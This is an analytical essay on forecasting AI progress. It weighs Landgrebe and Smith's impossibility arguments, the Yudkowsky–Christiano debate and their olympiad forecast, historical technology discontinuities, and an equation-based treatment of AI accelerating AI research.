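Another problem for Landgrebe and Smith is their view that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. The brain does this without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, so such a model can't be necessary for intelligent behaviour. They would reply that a brain, unlike a computer, doesn't work by running a mathematical model. The disagreement is then over whether a computer has to copy the brain's process or only match its results.

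Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, and that a perfect model may be unnecessary or even unhelpful. Smith supports the first point in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), where he says that overcoming the barriers would require "a revolution in mathematics" greater than the invention of calculus. That would make AGI very hard to build, but not impossible in principle.

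### What do current systems show?

Landgrebe and Smith do not accept high benchmark scores as evidence against their view, because models may have seen the questions during training and developers optimise for well-known tests. Leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, the programming problems featured in *AI 2027*. They scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a version that includes code from private companies, when it was released. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer tasks are also longer and harder, and that flawed benchmarks can't show that an ability is missing.

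They predict that machines will fail on test data that evaluators hold back from training and continually renew, because machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training text. Taken literally, this prediction is already wrong, since machines cope with users' long messages, almost all of which are new sequences. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are a more demanding test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on them with the standard harness.

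The weaker prediction that models will be less reliable in changing, open-ended work than on tests is still plausible. It fits the records from AI companies, in which models often complete long tasks but reliably complete only short ones. Landgrebe and Smith also argue in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* that language models know nothing and merely compute the most likely sequence of symbols. Even if that is true, a forecaster can't infer from it which tasks the next model will complete.

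### Jumps or many small improvements?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws the opposite conclusion. In late 2021 he debated the pace of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Yudkowsky expects decisive abilities to arrive in jumps, even if loss keeps following a smooth curve, and he argues that nobody knows which point on the curve goes with which ability. He compares this to a graph of human brain size over the last million years, which could have been smooth and still not have helped anyone predict when people would land on the Moon. An observer who had watched several other planets develop might know where on such a curve the important events happen, but we have seen only one planet.

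Christiano expects most important quantities to change continuously because many people are trying to improve them. Before anyone builds a machine that does a valuable job extremely well, someone will probably have built and sold one that does it slightly less well. Jumps are more likely where few people are trying. As a test of his view, Christiano predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year.

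The evolution of humans seems to support Yudkowsky's view, because people came to dominate the planet after a short period of evolution in which their brains only roughly tripled in size. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI companies do select for useful abilities, so they are unlikely to leave large, easy gains unused for long.

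Both sides could cite GPT-3. One participant in the discussion plotted progress on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models, and found GPT-3 only one or two years ahead of the trend. Another replied that this missed the point, because nobody had used the curve to predict that a model of that size would learn tasks from a few examples. Together, the plot and the reply are good evidence that GPT-3's loss was roughly predictable but its abilities were not. Researchers can now predict some scores from smaller models, but only for abilities they have a test for, and Yudkowsky is most worried about abilities that nobody has thought to test.

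### The olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano took a long time to find a question on which they gave clearly different odds. They settled on whether an AI system could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano first said less than 4%, but raised his estimate to 8% after looking through ten years of past papers and noticing that four correct answers out of six are often enough for gold. He gave a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave about 8% for a stricter version of the gold-medal question that also required the developers to publish the system.

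The two systems that reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 each solved five of the six problems and failed on the last, which is usually the hardest. Yudkowsky's odds on the medal were therefore more accurate than Christiano's, but the two systems' results were consistent with Christiano's low estimate for the hardest problem.

This is weak evidence about their general views. Yudkowsky gave the medal twice the probability that Christiano did in his final estimate, so the result should double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely to be correct should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of two thirds. Using Christiano's first estimate of 4% would raise that to 80%.

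Christiano had pointed out how slowly such evidence accumulates. Suppose one forecaster gives 12% and the other 4% to each of eight independent events. If none happens, the evidence favours the forecaster who said 4% by a factor of only 2. If exactly one happens, it favours the forecaster who said 12% by a factor of about 1.6.

Progress toward a gold medal also looks more like rapid improvement than a single jump. An OpenAI program had solved two olympiad problems by early 2022, and in 2024 Google DeepMind's systems came within one point of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems.

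Christiano made his biggest mistake when extrapolating a trend. He planned to draw roughly straight lines through the results of early theorem-proving programs. He guessed that after five years such programs would solve about 10% of the problems on the olympiad's shortlist, leaving out geometry and one kind of inequality. He warned that the trend was short and that the field had received little investment, so developers might find large gains quickly. Developers also changed the method. The early programs had used a formal language, but the systems that reached gold in 2025 were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. As in machine translation, someone who followed only the older method would have missed the one that overtook it.

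Yudkowsky argued that people can seldom rule out a development more than about two years ahead. He once asked a group of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, choosing a certain level of performance on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. The forecast was narrowly correct, as machines reached that level in the third year.

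### How often do technologies jump?

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, also expects gradual progress and finds it reassuring, because people can see dangerous abilities coming and prepare for them. This requires someone to be measuring the right ability, and the change must be slow enough to allow a response. A score of 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in July was a warning, but GPT-6 Astra doubled it within six weeks.

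Past technologies give a rough idea of how common jumps are. In a project summarised in 2020, AI Impacts examined nearly forty trends, including the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new record, its researchers extrapolated the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the record represented. If the longest bridge had been getting 10 metres longer each year, for example, and a new one beat the record by 500 metres, that would be about 50 years of progress.

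The researchers counted a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate as a discontinuity, and one of at least 100 years as a large discontinuity. They found ten events that clearly caused large ones, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. About a third of the trends contained at least one large discontinuity. The true share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends in which they suspected a jump. Still, some jumps came from methods with little connection to the old ones, such as nuclear fission, which could not have been predicted from a graph of the power of chemical explosives.

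By this standard, GPT-3's lead of one or two years was too small to count. But a jump measured in years of progress is very hard to achieve in a fast-moving field. At METR's long-run rate, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by about 400,000. Even a one-year lead could matter a great deal to a model's users and still be too small to count in a survey of this kind.

### AI that speeds up AI research

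Progress could also be faster than the trend if AI systems help to build better AI systems. Chalmers's *The Singularity* defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise to far more than human intelligence, in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Progress can accelerate in this way without emergent abilities, even if every ability improves smoothly, because the systems that research produces then contribute to further research.

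A simple equation shows when this happens. Let A be the capability of AI systems on some scale, and g its growth rate in per cent a year. If spending on people and chips stays constant, then

g = c · A^(f − d)

where c is a constant, f measures how strongly better AI speeds up research, and d measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(d − f) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take this long:

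| f − d | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| −0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |

When f is larger than d, growth accelerates. With a difference of 0.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 41 months, as happened with the weights in the parity problem. That is impossible, so something such as the supply of chips or the time that experiments take would have to slow progress. When f is smaller than d, AI still helps, but not enough to make up for the growing difficulty of the research.

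When feedback from AI assistance speeds up research as much as rising difficulty slows it down, the two effects cancel and capability grows along a straight line on a logarithmic axis. A steady trend is therefore compatible with strong feedback. A recent trend may already include some of the effect of AI assistance, so adding that effect to the trend without checking for overlap would be wrong.

Naam argued for diminishing returns in earlier blog posts on the singularity. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, so an AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam seems to overlook that the team had already built something twice as intelligent as itself. If the same rule applies to the team and to its creation, the next system is 1.4 times as intelligent as the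 first, and the one after that is 1.2 times as intelligent as the second. The improvements shrink as the systems approach four times the team's intelligence. Naam's conclusion that there would be no explosion still follows, but only if the difficulty grows that fast, and nobody has measured it for minds.

Companies have begun to publish data on how much AI contributes to their own AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software. Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

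These figures are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace this way. Writing code is only part of research, and a researcher who gets code sooner may still have to wait for chips to run the experiment. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude contributed, so the 26% is uncertain.

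A rapid rise in the share of work done by AI can have little effect on the pace of research at first and a large effect later. Under the same assumptions, raising the share from 0% to 26% makes research 1.35 times as fast, while raising it from 70% to 96% makes research 7.5 times as fast. Extrapolating linearly from the early speed-up would badly underestimate the later one. However, the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first, as Bar-Hillel warned about translation.

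Naam found a growing gap between forecasts and company records, which is a reason to doubt that the later stage is close. Research feedback depends mainly on how well a system performs at work, and one that often fails gives its supervisors more to check. But a model can also contribute through rare successes, for instance if it proposes a hundred changes to a training method and an automatic test picks out the one that helps.

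The overall trend doesn't clearly show whether feedback is occurring. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, which is consistent with either no feedback or feedback offset by growing difficulty. Spending on chips and researchers has also grown throughout that period. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether each improvement is taking more or less human work and computing power than the last.
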